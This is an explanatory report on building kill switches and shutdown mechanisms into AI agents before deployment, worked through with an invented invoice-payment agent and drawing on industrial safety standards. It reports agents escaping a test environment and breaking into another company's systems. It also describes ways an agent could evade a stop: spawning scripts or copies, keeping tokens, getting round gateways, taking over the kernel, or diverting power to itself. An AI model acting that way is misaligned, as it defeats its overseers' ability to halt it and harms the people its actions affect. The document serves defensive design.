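# Designing Kill Switches and Shutdown Mechanisms into AI Systems Before Deployment

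## The parts of an AI system and what it takes to stop one

A stop is any deliberate interruption of a running AI system, from a pause to a full shutdown. A kill switch is one form of stop, a mechanism that designers build in advance so that an authorised person or an automatic rule can halt the system at once. A chatbot that only answers questions is easy to stop, because the user can close the window and only text remains. It is harder to stop an agent, which is an AI model joined to software that lets it carry out multi-step tasks with tools, for instance to search a database or send a payment. An agent's work runs through several programs, often on more than one company's computers, so "There's no single plug to pull," according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

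Companies and lawmakers began to treat this as urgent in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later, as IT Brew reported in *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. In August, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to make sure they can immediately halt any agents they run, as Turner reported in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*.

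### How an agent acts

A language model takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a file, contact a bank or start another program; conventional software does those things, based on what the model has written. In *How tool use works*, Anthropic says of its Claude models, "The model never runs anything on its own."

A program sends the model a task, a list of the available tools and the required format of each tool's inputs. The model returns either a final answer or a structured request containing a tool's name and input values. The program runs the requested operation and sends the result back to the model in a new message. The program repeats this cycle until the model returns something other than a tool request. OpenAI describes the same sequence for its own models, with the customer's code carrying out each call.

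Suppose the model returns a request to pay a supplier £500. The request is only text, and no money moves until a program with access to the bank account sends the instruction to the bank. If the program discards the request, the payment doesn't happen, even if the model would have ignored an order to stop. Most of what follows about stopping agents relies on this separation between the model and the program that carries out its requests.

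However, Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. One request from the customer can then start several searches or code runs, which have usually all finished by the time the customer's program receives the response. The model still only produces text, but Anthropic's software acts on that text, so the customer's program cannot intervene before each operation runs.

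### The parts and who runs them

A hypothetical company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent makes 12 payments a minute, averaging £500 each, so it pays out £6,000 a minute, or £360,000 an hour. It starts two other agents, called sub-agents, and gives each a share of the invoices. The sub-agents check their invoices and request payment. The company rents the model from an outside provider.

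| Part | What it does in the invoice system | Who usually runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Turns invoices and instructions into text, including payment requests | The provider, meaning the organisation that supplies the AI system or model |
| Inference service | The computers and software that run the model and return its output | The provider, often on machines that belong to an infrastructure operator such as a cloud company |
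| Orchestrator | The software that runs the agent, passes it tasks and starts its sub-agents | The deployer, meaning the organisation that puts the system to use |
| Sub-agents | Check invoices and request payments | The deployer, through the orchestrator |
| Tool gateway | A checkpoint through which an agent's requests to other software must pass | The deployer, or a firm that it hires |
| Credentials | Digital keys that let an agent use an account or service; here they are access tokens, which expire after 60 minutes | An identity service issues them, and each outside service decides whether to accept them |
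| Outside services | Here, a bank that queues payment instructions and releases them every 15 minutes | Independent companies |

No single row of the table holds the whole agent, which consists of a loop in the orchestrator, a stored record of the conversation so far, and a series of calls to the inference service. A sub-agent is another such loop with its own conversation. In joint guidance from 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom point out that some systems create sub-agents autonomously and that operators cannot always see them.

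Control of the system is divided among the invented company, its inference provider and its bank. The company can shut down its orchestrator, but it cannot switch off the inference service, which probably serves thousands of other customers. The provider can refuse the company's requests, but it cannot see the bank account or tell a forged invoice from a real one. The bank can hold a payment, but only if someone asks it to or its own checks catch the problem. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous systems, Perez (2026) treats this division of control as what distinguishes agents from escalators and process plants, because a stop at one point may leave the activity running at another.

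A deployer may instead download a model and run it on its own machines. The deployer is then the one who can switch off the inference service, and the provider is no longer involved. A commentary in Gulf News points out that a provider's control over its own service does not automatically extend to copies of the model that other organisations operate.

### What ending the main process leaves behind

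Suppose the invoice agent starts to pay forged invoices. An employee notices and ends the agent's main process, the running program that drives the main agent. The dashboard stops showing activity, but payments may continue.

Whether sub-agents keep running after their parent agent stops depends on details of the orchestrator that few people outside the engineering team will have read. *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, from the developers of OpenClaw, a program for running agents, sets out these details unusually fully. In OpenClaw, an explicit stop aimed at a particular run of the parent also cancels that run's sub-agents and any sub-agents they have started in turn. Sub-agents that have already started keep running if the parent finishes normally, times out, or receives a general abort command that does not identify the run.

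If someone kills the whole OpenClaw program and later restarts it, the program automatically resumes sub-agents that the shutdown recently interrupted, continuing from their saved conversations. The developers included this so that a crash would not destroy hours of work, and they limit how often the program can revive the same sub-agent in quick succession. But if the invoice system worked the same way, an employee who killed the program and then restarted it to find out what had gone wrong could also restart the payments.

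Work can also persist on the provider's servers. With an ordinary OpenAI request, a customer cancels the response by closing the connection. In OpenAI's background mode, which is meant for long tasks, the response keeps running after the connection drops, and the customer must send a separate command to cancel it. An uncollected response is only text, so it can't take an action such as making a payment by itself. The continued work matters if the provider's servers are also running tools, or if a restarted orchestrator collects the response and acts on it.

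Most of this persistence is deliberate. Microsoft (2026) describes it as fault tolerance in its own agent software, because a network failure should not ruin a long job. Anthropic tells users of its coding agent that a session keeps running after they close its display, so they can leave and come back. Sometimes the persistence looks like a defect. *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes* describes test programs, started by an agent in the code editor Cursor, that kept running after the editor had shut. This is one user's bug report, so it is weak evidence of how common the fault is. The deliberate cases matter more because nobody will fix them. An engineer who designs a job to survive accidental interruptions has to do extra work so that people can still stop it on purpose.

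Ending a process does not cancel the access tokens it has handed out. In the invoice system, a sub-agent with a newly issued token can go on using the bank account for up to 60 minutes. If the two sub-agents already hold enough invoices and keep up their usual pace, they can make 720 payments in that time, worth £360,000. To prevent this, the company would need to revoke the tokens, which means cancelling them so that services no longer accept them, but this is not always possible. In Microsoft 365, for example, an administrator can revoke the refresh tokens that are used to obtain new access tokens. However, *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens*, a page from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warns that nobody can revoke the access tokens themselves, which expire by default after one hour, as in the invented invoice example.

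An outside application can also keep accepting a session it opened earlier, even after an administrator has disabled the user's account centrally. Microsoft explains that once an application has issued its own session token to a user, Microsoft's identity service cannot directly revoke that token, and the application must do so.

Finally, there are the payments the agent has already sent. An instruction waiting at the bank is an in-flight action, which is one the agent has sent or scheduled but that is not yet complete when someone orders the stop. Ending the agent does not recall it. The queue can hold up to 15 minutes of work, which is 180 payments worth £90,000, and the bank will release them on schedule unless somebody intervenes. Gulf News makes the same point with a hypothetical payment agent, and adds that staff would have to establish whether each payment was pending, completed or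 could still be stopped. This is slow if nobody has recorded which instructions came from the agent.

So the employee has ended a process without bringing the system to a safe state. Designers define this state in advance as one in which the halted system and whatever it was controlling do no further harm. By Turner's account, the NCSC similarly advises that stopping the AI process may not be enough, and that organisations should also be able to restrict network access quickly and cut the link between agents and the infrastructure that runs the model. In the invoice system, those measures would probably stop the sub-agents but would not affect the bank's queue.

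### Why the design has to come before launch

A company without a kill switch can still ask its bank to freeze its account. But a freeze also blocks wages, rent and payments to every legitimate supplier, so an employee who is not yet sure that anything is wrong will hesitate to request one. To stop the agent while the rest of the business keeps running, the company has to build the necessary features into the system beforehand.

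One of these is a separate identity for each agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to give every agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates. If the invoice agent, its sub-agents and the payroll software all share one key, revoking it stops both the forged invoices and the wages. To separate them, engineers must issue new keys, install each in the right program and have the bank recognise them, while the old key still works and money is still going out. The agencies also describe a scenario in which weak identity controls help hide an attack. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems and reviews the permissions only at first deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and approves payments through it. Since every payment goes out under the trusted agent's identity, the logs look legitimate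 and the organisation is slow to notice.

A checkpoint on every request is even harder to improvise. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that a central service verify identity and permission for each request. They warn against checking only at start-up, because an attacker can then exploit an outdated approval. Checking every request also helps with stopping a system, because withdrawing an agent's permission takes effect at its next request. If the invoice agents connect directly to the bank, there is no central point at which to check their requests. Engineers would have to build one, reroute every connection through it and close the direct routes, and they could not be confident that they had found every direct route.

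The deployer also needs a list of running agents. The agencies advise keeping a trusted registry, periodically comparing it with the agents that are actually live, and denying access to any agent or key not listed in it. The last rule matters most during an incident because it also blocks sub-agents that nobody knew about. Without a registry, staff have to reconstruct the list from logs while new sub-agents may still be starting. Even a list that software keeps up to date may be wrong. OpenClaw stops counting an unfinished run as active after two hours, or after a longer limit if the operator has set one, because a missing end time does not prove that a sub-agent is still running. Since the listed status is only an inference, a deployer who relies on it should check it against what the tool gateway and the bank are receiving.

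Companies often add controls of this sort after launch. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert told IT Brew that firms should inventory their agents, sort them into smaller groups, give each workload an identity and use cloud platforms' existing controls to limit or revoke access. Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends sending agents' requests through a gateway and giving agents credentials that expire, so that none can run indefinitely. A firm can do all of this after launch if nothing is going wrong at the time. If something were going wrong in the invoice system, more than £1 million would go out during a morning spent on the inventory alone.

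## What counts as a stop: power cuts, ordered shutdowns, pauses and safe states

An order to stop the invoice agent could mean ending every process immediately, letting it finish the current payment first, or freezing it with its memory intact. Each leaves the bank account and the company's records in a different state. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none that specifies what a safe halt requires. Engineers of industrial machinery have had to be more exact, because a machine that stops the wrong way can injure someone nearby.

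### Emergency stops on machines

ISO 13850 is the international standard for emergency stops. According to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a person must be able to trigger the stop with a single action, such as pressing a button, and the stop must override the machine's other functions and be available at all times. Each button's span of control may be one section of a machine, the whole machine or a group of machines, and people must be able to tell at the button what it covers. A button marked "stop" on the invoice agent's dashboard would fail this last requirement if it ended the main agent but left the sub-agents running.

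Even in machinery, an emergency stop does not always reduce the risk, and BSI's *Safety of machinery emergency stop function principles for design* exempts machines on which it would not.

A companion standard, IEC 60204-1, divides stops into three categories according to what happens to the power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarizes them. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the actuators (the motors and other parts that move the machine). A category 1 stop keeps the actuators powered until the machine has come to rest, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on. *Stop Category*, a page from the industrial sensor maker wenglor, adds that categories 0 and 1 are suitable when there is danger, while category 2 is only for changing the machine's operating mode. This is probably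 because a powered motor can move again if the control system malfunctions.

A gradual stop can be safer than an immediate one, as it is on an escalator. Perez describes a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which brings the steps to rest within 60 inches so that riders keep their balance. The emergency button stops the steps at once, and pressing it needlessly can injure people.

Unix-family operating systems, which run most servers, have a rough counterpart for each category. A kill signal ends a program instantly. A terminate signal is a request to finish current work and exit. Administrators commonly follow it with a kill signal if the program is still running after a grace period. Another signal freezes the program in memory until someone resumes it.

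However, cutting power to a motor stops it from moving anything, while killing an agent's process may not end its access. The closer equivalent of power is the agent's access, meaning its tokens and its route through the tool gateway. A category 0 stop would therefore withdraw the invoice agent's access immediately. A category 1 stop would let it finish some specified work first, and a category 2 stop would pause it but leave its access intact. The warning about category 2 also applies here, since a single command could make a paused agent with valid tokens start paying again.

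The two suppliers' pages also differ slightly on category 1. Schneider Electric describes keeping the power on until the machine has stopped, while wenglor describes cutting it after a delay. Software designers face the same choice. A fixed grace period may end before the program finishes its work, but waiting for confirmation could take forever if the program hangs or misbehaves. Designers usually have the system wait for confirmation up to a time limit, then force the program to stop.

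### Five kinds of stop

The machine categories describe how something comes to rest. An operator of an AI system must also decide how much of it to halt.

| Kind of stop | What it means | In the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | All the system's processes end and its access ends with them; running it again requires a fresh start | No agent runs and no token works |
| Pause | Activity ceases but the system keeps its working state and can resume from there | The agents freeze halfway through their invoices |
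| Throttling | The system keeps working, at a lower rate or within a lower limit | The gateway passes one payment a minute instead of 12 |
| Loss of one capability | The system keeps working without a particular tool, permission or type of task | The agents still check invoices but cannot request payments |
| Return to an earlier version | A previous model, set of instructions or program replaces the current one | The company reinstates last month's agent |

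Throttling is the weakest of these. At one payment a minute, the company would still pay out £500 a minute, or £30,000 an hour, and if the invoices are forged, throttling only slows the theft. It is useful when staff suspect a fault but cannot yet show one, because a mistake in either direction does little harm.

Restoring an earlier version of a system does not reverse what the system has done, though people easily confuse the two. Reinstating last month's agent does not bring back any money, and it does not prevent further losses if that agent would have accepted the same forged invoices. *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from the Australian research agency CSIRO, includes a fallback for reversal, which returns the system to its state before it carried out the AI's decision. The pattern is mainly meant to let people switch off the AI component while the rest of the system keeps running.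 CSIRO notes the drawback that the result then depends on the quality of the non-AI parts, which in the invoice company might be two clerks and a spreadsheet.

Lawmakers have started to distinguish between these measures. According to Perez, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to stop inference, end a customer's access, suspend an identified pattern of use, and shut the system down. It also mentions throttling and switching to a backup or an earlier version.

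A narrower stop needs more preparation. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez recounts. Similarly, if the invoice company's agents used the same token to read invoices and to request payments, revoking it would stop both.

### Fail-safe design and the dead man's switch

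All of these stops depend on an order from a person or a rule, and the order may not arrive. Engineers call a design fail-safe if its failure leaves the system in a harmless condition. On many railways, a signal arm drops to "stop" if the cable that raises it breaks. Chemical plants commonly have automatic shutdown systems that, on losing power or signal, move the process towards a safe state. Perez recalls that in 2017 attackers planted malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant to reprogram its safety controllers. Investigators found the malware only because the controllers failed into their safe condition and shut the plant down.

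A dead man's switch applies the same idea to the operator. It lets a machine run only while a person keeps doing something, such as holding down a handle or pedal, and stops the machine if the person collapses or walks away. The switch can fail if something other than an attentive person holds the control down. In 2003, near Waterfall in Australia, a train driver had a heart attack and his slumped body kept the pedal pressed, so the train ran on and derailed. Many newer trains also sound a warning at intervals, and brake unless the driver releases the control and presses it again.

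An expiring token works like a slow dead man's switch. If the identity service stops renewing the invoice agents' tokens, their access ends within the hour, or sooner if the tokens have shorter lifetimes. But companies usually have a program renew tokens, and it will keep renewing them when nobody is watching the agents, much as the driver's body kept the pedal down. For renewal to show that someone is supervising, it has to depend on an action that only an attentive supervisor would take.

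The tool gateway also needs a rule for its own failures. If it loses contact with the service that lists which agents may act, it can either refuse every request until contact returns (failing closed) or allow them all (failing open). Refusing is safer for payments, since the worst result is a late payment, but it is the wrong choice for an electronic lock on a fire exit, because people inside need the door to open.

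### When an abrupt halt causes the accident

In a chemical plant, the running process may itself keep heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so cutting the power can set off a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order, following written procedures, which Perez calls a sequenced shutdown. The procedure is only one of several layers of protection. If the operators miss an alarm, automatic valves close, and if those fail, relief valves and physical containment limit the release. US safety law likewise allows people to wind an operation down in an orderly way, even when a court halts work because of imminent danger.

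One example in Perez is a railway accident. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to keep up their pressure. Later that night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. With the locomotive off, the air pressure leaked away, and shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

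The train had already stopped, and shutting down its engine was a sensible response to a fire, but nobody had checked what the engine was holding in place. Regulators responded with rules on securing parked trains, including a ban on leaving a locomotive unattended on a main line while it was coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

### What a safe state has to specify

A system is in a safe state when neither it nor anything it controls does further harm. The EU AI Act also uses the term "safe state" but doesn't define it. Whether the idea is precise enough to build from depends on how well it applies to systems that have no obvious "off" position.

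Stopping an agent halfway through a database change is harmless if the whole change is a single transaction, because a standard database discards the unfinished part when the connection drops. But if the agent is converting the bank details of 5,000 suppliers to a new format in batches, and someone kills it after 3,000, payments to some suppliers may fail because other software expects all the records to be in one format. The safe states are the fully old version and the fully new one, and the designer has to specify which one the system should reach, and how.

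A similar gap can occur between two organisations, because no single transaction covers both the company's ledger and the bank. If the invoice agent stops after sending a payment but before recording it, the ledger still shows the invoice as unpaid, and a restarted agent may pay it again.

An agent heating an oven is simpler in one respect, because a cold oven is safe. However, the oven may keep following its last instruction after the agent ends, so the stop also has to turn off the heating element. In one of Perez's scenarios, such an oven overheats while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system. The proposed remedy is a manual control on the appliance that anyone present can use.

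If the agent is driving a car at speed, cutting all power leaves it unable to steer or brake well, so the usual aim is to stop the car somewhere out of traffic. Similarly, a passenger alarm on current trains applies the brakes if the train is at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who may continue to the next platform so that people can get out. When US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, they let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

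Even a well-chosen safe state can be wrong for the circumstances. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over, as its designers intended after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, but the software had not correctly detected what had happened, and staying still would have been better. Perez notes that California suspended Cruise's permits.

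The hardest case is an agent that continuously matches a plant's power supply to demand, because there may be no state in which the plant can safely go without control. The safe state is then a handover to a simpler controller or a human crew, which is possible only if somebody has kept that replacement ready. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity to its own computing and takes down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, and capacity takes several days to return. A loss on that scale is realistic, since a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in early September 2026, with no AI involved.

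The definition holds up, but "do no further harm" is too vague to build from. For each thing the system controls, a usable specification includes the condition it should be left in, what will hold it there once the AI is no longer running, and for how long. The train above Lac-Mégantic, for example, stayed at rest only until its air brakes lost pressure.

### Is cutting everything always the safe default?

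Many people instinctively feel that an operator in doubt should cut everything. The argument for this is stronger than it looks from the examples above. A misbehaving system does harm by acting, and it cannot act without power or access, so removing both stops the harm. Staff in an emergency also rarely know what is wrong, so they are poorly equipped to choose among subtle options, and in the invoice system each minute of discussion costs £6,000.

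The first premise, that the harm comes only from what the system does next, is the one that fails. The cut may allow harm that the system was preventing, such as from a pressure rise or a power imbalance. The system's earlier actions may also cause harm that the cut does not stop, such as through payments already waiting at the bank. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have addressed the first of these problems by requiring developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

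A serious objection to an orderly wind-down, though, is that it gives a misbehaving agent more time. A three-minute wind-down would cost the invoice company up to £18,000, and a capable agent working against its operators could use those minutes to hide evidence or start copies of itself.

Most of this conflict goes away if the AI takes no part in its own wind-down. Operators can cut the agent's access at once and have conventional software or people safely stop whatever it controlled. For the car, that requires an independent controller that can steer and brake. The invoice agent is easier because nothing depends on it from minute to minute, and the main harm from a sudden cut is that suppliers are paid late. A reasonable default is therefore to cut the AI off immediately but keep power on the things it controls until something else has made them safe. Where no replacement controller exists,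 a designer cannot follow this default and should probably not have given the agent control.

### An ordered stop of the invoice agent

Suppose forged invoices start to arrive, mixed with genuine ones, just after the bank releases a batch of payments. Forty minutes later, an employee orders a stop. By then the agents have sent 480 payments worth £240,000. The bank has released two more batches and will release another in five minutes.

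The system first stops accepting new work. The tool gateway rejects every payment request from the three agents, and the orchestrator stops assigning invoices, so they collect in the inbox. From this point the company's exposure no longer grows.

Next, the orchestrator blocks the main agent from starting replacements, then ends the two sub-agents and finally the main agent. Ending the main agent first could leave the sub-agents with nothing in charge of them. Briefly freezing each agent before ending it helps because its conversation can then be copied, and that record may exist only in memory. A pause is useful as a step in this shutdown but would be a poor substitute for it. The company also cancels what tokens it can and turns off any feature that revives interrupted agents, such as the one in OpenClaw.

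Meanwhile, with five minutes until the next release, the company can't examine 120 payments one by one, so it asks the bank to hold the whole batch and examines it afterwards. This works only if the company and the bank have agreed beforehand on how to request a hold and who may do so. Staff then sort the payments by how far they have gone. Suppose the earlier batch has reached the payees' accounts and the later one has not.

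| Stage | Payments | Value | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending in the bank's queue | 120 | £60,000 | Cancel the forged ones and release the rest |
| Released but not settled | 180 | £90,000 | Ask the bank to recall the forged ones, with no certainty of success |
| Settled, so the payee has the money | 180 | £90,000 | Ask for the money back, or go to the police and the courts |

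The sorting should rely on the gateway's and the bank's records, not on the agent's account of what it paid. A few payments may fit none of the rows, because the stop interrupted the exchange and nobody knows whether the bank received the instruction. Staff should look these up by reference number rather than send them again, which could pay the supplier twice.

The only payments that the company can be confident of getting back are those still in the bank's 15-minute queue. That makes the queue the most useful part of the system now, although it looked like a hazard when an employee ended only the main process. Designers can often make an agent's actions reversible just by delaying them.

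Throughout, the company preserves as evidence the agents' conversations, their requests and the replies they received, their stored memory, and the exact versions of the model and instructions. Perez warns that cutting the power can destroy or corrupt the logs needed to reconstruct events, and does nothing about effects outside the system. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve the model and its operating data when a stop is ordered, and Perez found no other US proposal that would.

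### Reversing what the agent has done

For decades, computer scientists have studied how to reverse half-finished work. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem considered long-running database jobs, such as processing insurance claims. Running such a job as a single transaction would lock other users out of the records for hours. They proposed splitting it into a series of smaller transactions, T1 to Tn, which they called a saga. For each transaction Ti, the programmer also writes a compensating transaction, Ci, that undoes its effect. If the job fails after Tj, the system runs the compensating transactions in reverse order, from Cj back to C1.

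In the invoice system, T1 might approve an invoice, T2 set money aside in the budget, T3 send the payment and T4 email the supplier to confirm it. If the stop comes after T3, the company cancels the payment, returns the money to the budget and withdraws the approval, in that order.

A compensating transaction does not restore the exact earlier state. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline example, the system must undo a booking by subtracting one from the current number of reservations. It cannot restore the old number, because other customers may have booked in the meantime. A saga also does not notify anyone who saw the intermediate result. If T4 has already run, the supplier may have shipped goods because of the email, and cancelling the payment will not reverse the shipment.

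Some actions have no effective compensation. Once a fraudster has withdrawn the money, asking for it back is unlikely to achieve much. Financial trades fall somewhere in between, and Perez describes unwinding completed trades as slow, costly and incomplete.

Agents make compensation harder in two ways. First, an agent chooses its steps as it goes, while the programmer of a saga knows them in advance, so an agent's compensations have to belong to its tools. Whoever connects an agent to a "send payment" tool also supplies a "cancel payment" tool, and any tool without a counterpart gets a delay or needs human approval. Second, compensation also requires access. If the stop cancels every credential that can reach the bank, nobody can cancel the payments, so the company needs a separate recovery credential that the agents can never use and that still works after the stop. Perez reports that many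 agents already in use lack even a basic way to roll back their actions.

### Restarting

According to iTeh Standards, ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to stay in force until someone deliberately resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine. It only makes a restart possible, which a person must then decide on separately. The person who releases the button may not know why a colleague pressed it, or whether someone still has an arm in the machine. A diagram in the standard's first edition (ISO, 1996) already showed the stop, reset and restart as separate stages.

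Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* says that, under the equivalent US standard, a category 0 stop requires both a reset to the initial state and relays that do not retain their last position. When power returns, the machine therefore cannot resume from where it stopped.

Hosting platforms commonly restart a program that has died, so the invoice agent's stop order should be a setting stored outside the orchestrator, which the orchestrator checks whenever it starts and cannot change. Clearing the setting should not start anything by itself. When someone does start the agent, it should begin with a fresh conversation, because the old one may contain the forged invoices or an attacker's instructions. The company keeps the old conversation as evidence.

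Aviation offers a model for what to show before a restart. US regulators lifted the 737 MAX grounding in November 2020, after 20 months, once they had specified the corrections every aircraft needed before flying again. Perez notes that the grounding order set no return date and did not wait for the accident investigation to finish. The aircraft's return depended on proof that the danger had been removed. Similarly, Anthropic brought back its two withdrawn models in stages after training a filter to block the misuse that had worried the government.

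The invoice company would need to show that it had found and closed the route the forged invoices took, and that a test batch of similar forgeries no longer got through. It should also have accounted for all 480 payments, reconciled the ledger with the bank, and issued new credentials. Most of this is quick if the stop was a false alarm.

After that, staff can use the milder kinds of stop to bring the agents back in stages. The agents might first check invoices without being able to pay them, while staff compare the agents' decisions with their own. The agents might then make one payment a minute, which limits a repeat of the fraud to £30,000 an hour, before returning to 12 a minute.

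## Where in the system a stop can act

A stop order has no effect until some part of the system enforces it. When the invoice company stopped its agents, the tool gateway refused their payment requests, the orchestrator ended the agents, and the bank held the payments in its queue. A control point is a place in the system where designers can enforce a stop. A typical agent has seven: its own process, the orchestrator, the tool gateway, its credentials, its network connections, the inference service and the computing hardware. Control points differ in what keeps running after a stop, who controls them and whether the agent could tamper with them.

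The UK's NCSC recommended controls at several of these points in a blog post of 20 August 2026, which it plans to replace with formal guidance. The post responded to several incidents in which AI models had done things that nobody authorised. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, organisations should maintain an emergency shutdown that lets them rapidly "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that they should not rely solely on the safeguards that come with a model or agent framework, which may be too weak for riskier uses.

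### The agent's own process

The simplest kill switch is a line of code in the agent's program that checks for a stop setting before each step and exits if it finds one. Zerocopy Systems' *The Problem Is Architectural*, a vendor's blog post about automated trading, lists several ways this can fail. The agent may act between the check and the exit, a bug may corrupt the stop signal, or text planted by an attacker may suppress the check. The service that orders the stop may also crash before the agent does.

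Another weakness of the post's sample code is that it reads the stop setting from an environment variable. A program receives its environment variables when it starts, so changing the variable later does not affect an agent that is already running.

A kill signal is more reliable because the operating system enforces it and the program cannot ignore it. But it ends only the process it is sent to, so the sub-agents may keep making payments. Anyone with administrator rights on the machine can send the signal. An agent that can run commands under the same account as its own program can interfere by editing the stop check or starting a second copy of itself. Stopping a single process has the advantage of disturbing almost nothing else.

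### The orchestrator

An orchestrator can stop an agent without ending any program. It stops sending the model messages, discards any tool requests that come back, and does the same for the sub-agents. Because the orchestrator started all three invoice agents, one command to it can stop all three. The deployer usually has this control, but if it rents the orchestrator as an online service, it has only the stop commands the vendor offers.

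A stop at the orchestrator misses any process the orchestrator does not track. For example, an agent that can run code might write a script that pays invoices from a list and start it as a separate program. The script can keep running without the model, and the orchestrator may have no record of it because it tracks conversations, not programs.

Designers can close this gap by running each agent in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that restricts which files, programs and networks the software inside can use. An orchestrator that can destroy the whole sandbox can end the script along with the agent. The chip maker NVIDIA publishes open-source sandbox software. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the software's restrictions on files and networks still apply when an agent runs code it has written or starts further processes, and a central component manages many sandboxes at once.

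An agent has more contact with the orchestrator than with most other control points, because it asks the orchestrator to start sub-agents. An agent that can also edit the orchestrator's settings can undo a stop. Shutting down the whole orchestrator also halts every other agent running on it, such as one that answers suppliers' emails.

### The tool gateway

A gateway that refuses an agent's requests can stop the agent from acting even though its programs are still running. The invoice company changes one rule from "allow" to "deny", and the next payment request fails.

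In OpenShell, a component called the supervisor does this job, and each sandbox has its own. NVIDIA uses the name "Gateway" for the central component that manages the sandboxes. The supervisor denies access by default and checks each outgoing request against the operator's policy. For some common types of traffic, it can allow an agent to read from a service but not write to it. The invoice agents could then check whether the bank had released a payment but not create one. NVIDIA runs the supervisor outside the agent's process so that nothing the model writes can change its decisions.

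A gateway cannot stop requests that bypass it. Some go through direct connections that engineers forgot to close, and others go to tools, such as web search, that the provider runs on its own servers. The gateway also cannot recall a payment instruction it has already passed to the bank. The agents keep running too, so the company keeps paying for their use of the model, and a capable agent may look for a way around the gateway. The company should therefore shut down the agents as well.

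NVIDIA also supplies a tool that uses formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions stay within limits the operator has set. If they don't, the tool can identify a specific action that exceeds the limits. A deployer could use it before launch to check the policy that will apply during a stop and discover, for example, that "deny all payments" still allows a refund. The tool checks only the permissions described to it, so it would miss a forgotten connection.

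### Credentials

Revoking an agent's credentials blocks it from using an outside service such as a bank, even if it has found a route there that nobody knew about, because the service itself refuses the request. The deployer's identity administrators revoke the credentials, but each service decides when to stop accepting them. If nobody can revoke a token early, the agent can keep using it until it expires.

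The company also has to find every credential. The NCSC tells organisations to consider four types as part of an agent's potential "blast radius", the area its actions could damage. Infosecurity Magazine lists them as API keys, which identify a program to a service; OAuth grants, which let one application act for a user in another; SSH keys, which give access to remote machines; and sessions that are already open. If the company revokes the bank tokens but misses an SSH key for the accounting server, the agent can still log in to that server and may find other credentials stored there.

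An agent that holds a credential can copy it, pass it to a sub-agent or, if the account allows, use it to create another. A better design never gives the agent the real credential. OpenShell's supervisor keeps it outside the sandbox and inserts it into a request only after the request passes the access checks. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime prevents AI agents from stealing API keys* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the model's API key, in which software outside the sandbox removes any key the agent supplied and adds the real one.

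This largely solves the problem of the 60-minute tokens. If the tokens are stored only in the gateway, the company can delete them there, and the agents lose access at their next request even though the bank would still accept the tokens. The remaining danger is that someone has already copied a token from the gateway.

### Network connections

Operators can also block an agent's traffic or disconnect its machine from the network. The NCSC recommends that networks deny connections by default where possible and allow only those the agent needs. This also makes a stop easier, because operators have a short list of connections to close. On an open network, they would first have to work out what the agent had been contacting.

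Many firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so engineers may also have to close the ones already open. Isolating a machine can cut off its logs and the staff's remote access, so designers need a separate link to manage it. The agent may keep running and can still change or delete files on the machine. Other programs there also lose their connections.

Whether the agent can reverse the block depends on where the firewall runs. According to NVIDIA's documentation, OpenShell's sandboxes rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to enforce their limits. An agent that took control of the kernel could remove both the sandbox and any firewall on the same machine.

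Sentry, which NVIDIA announced in September 2026, monitors AI agents and can quarantine and stop one that tries to cross its software boundary. It runs on the BlueField-4 data processing unit, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. In NVIDIA's reference design, this unit sits between the agent and its model, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026). Because Sentry does not depend on the server's operating system, it should keep working after an agent has escaped its sandbox or compromised the server, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*.

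Sentry adds an independent place in hardware from which to block access and communication. Some headlines called it a hardware kill switch, including Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, but the text of that article describes a safety net and not a universal off switch.

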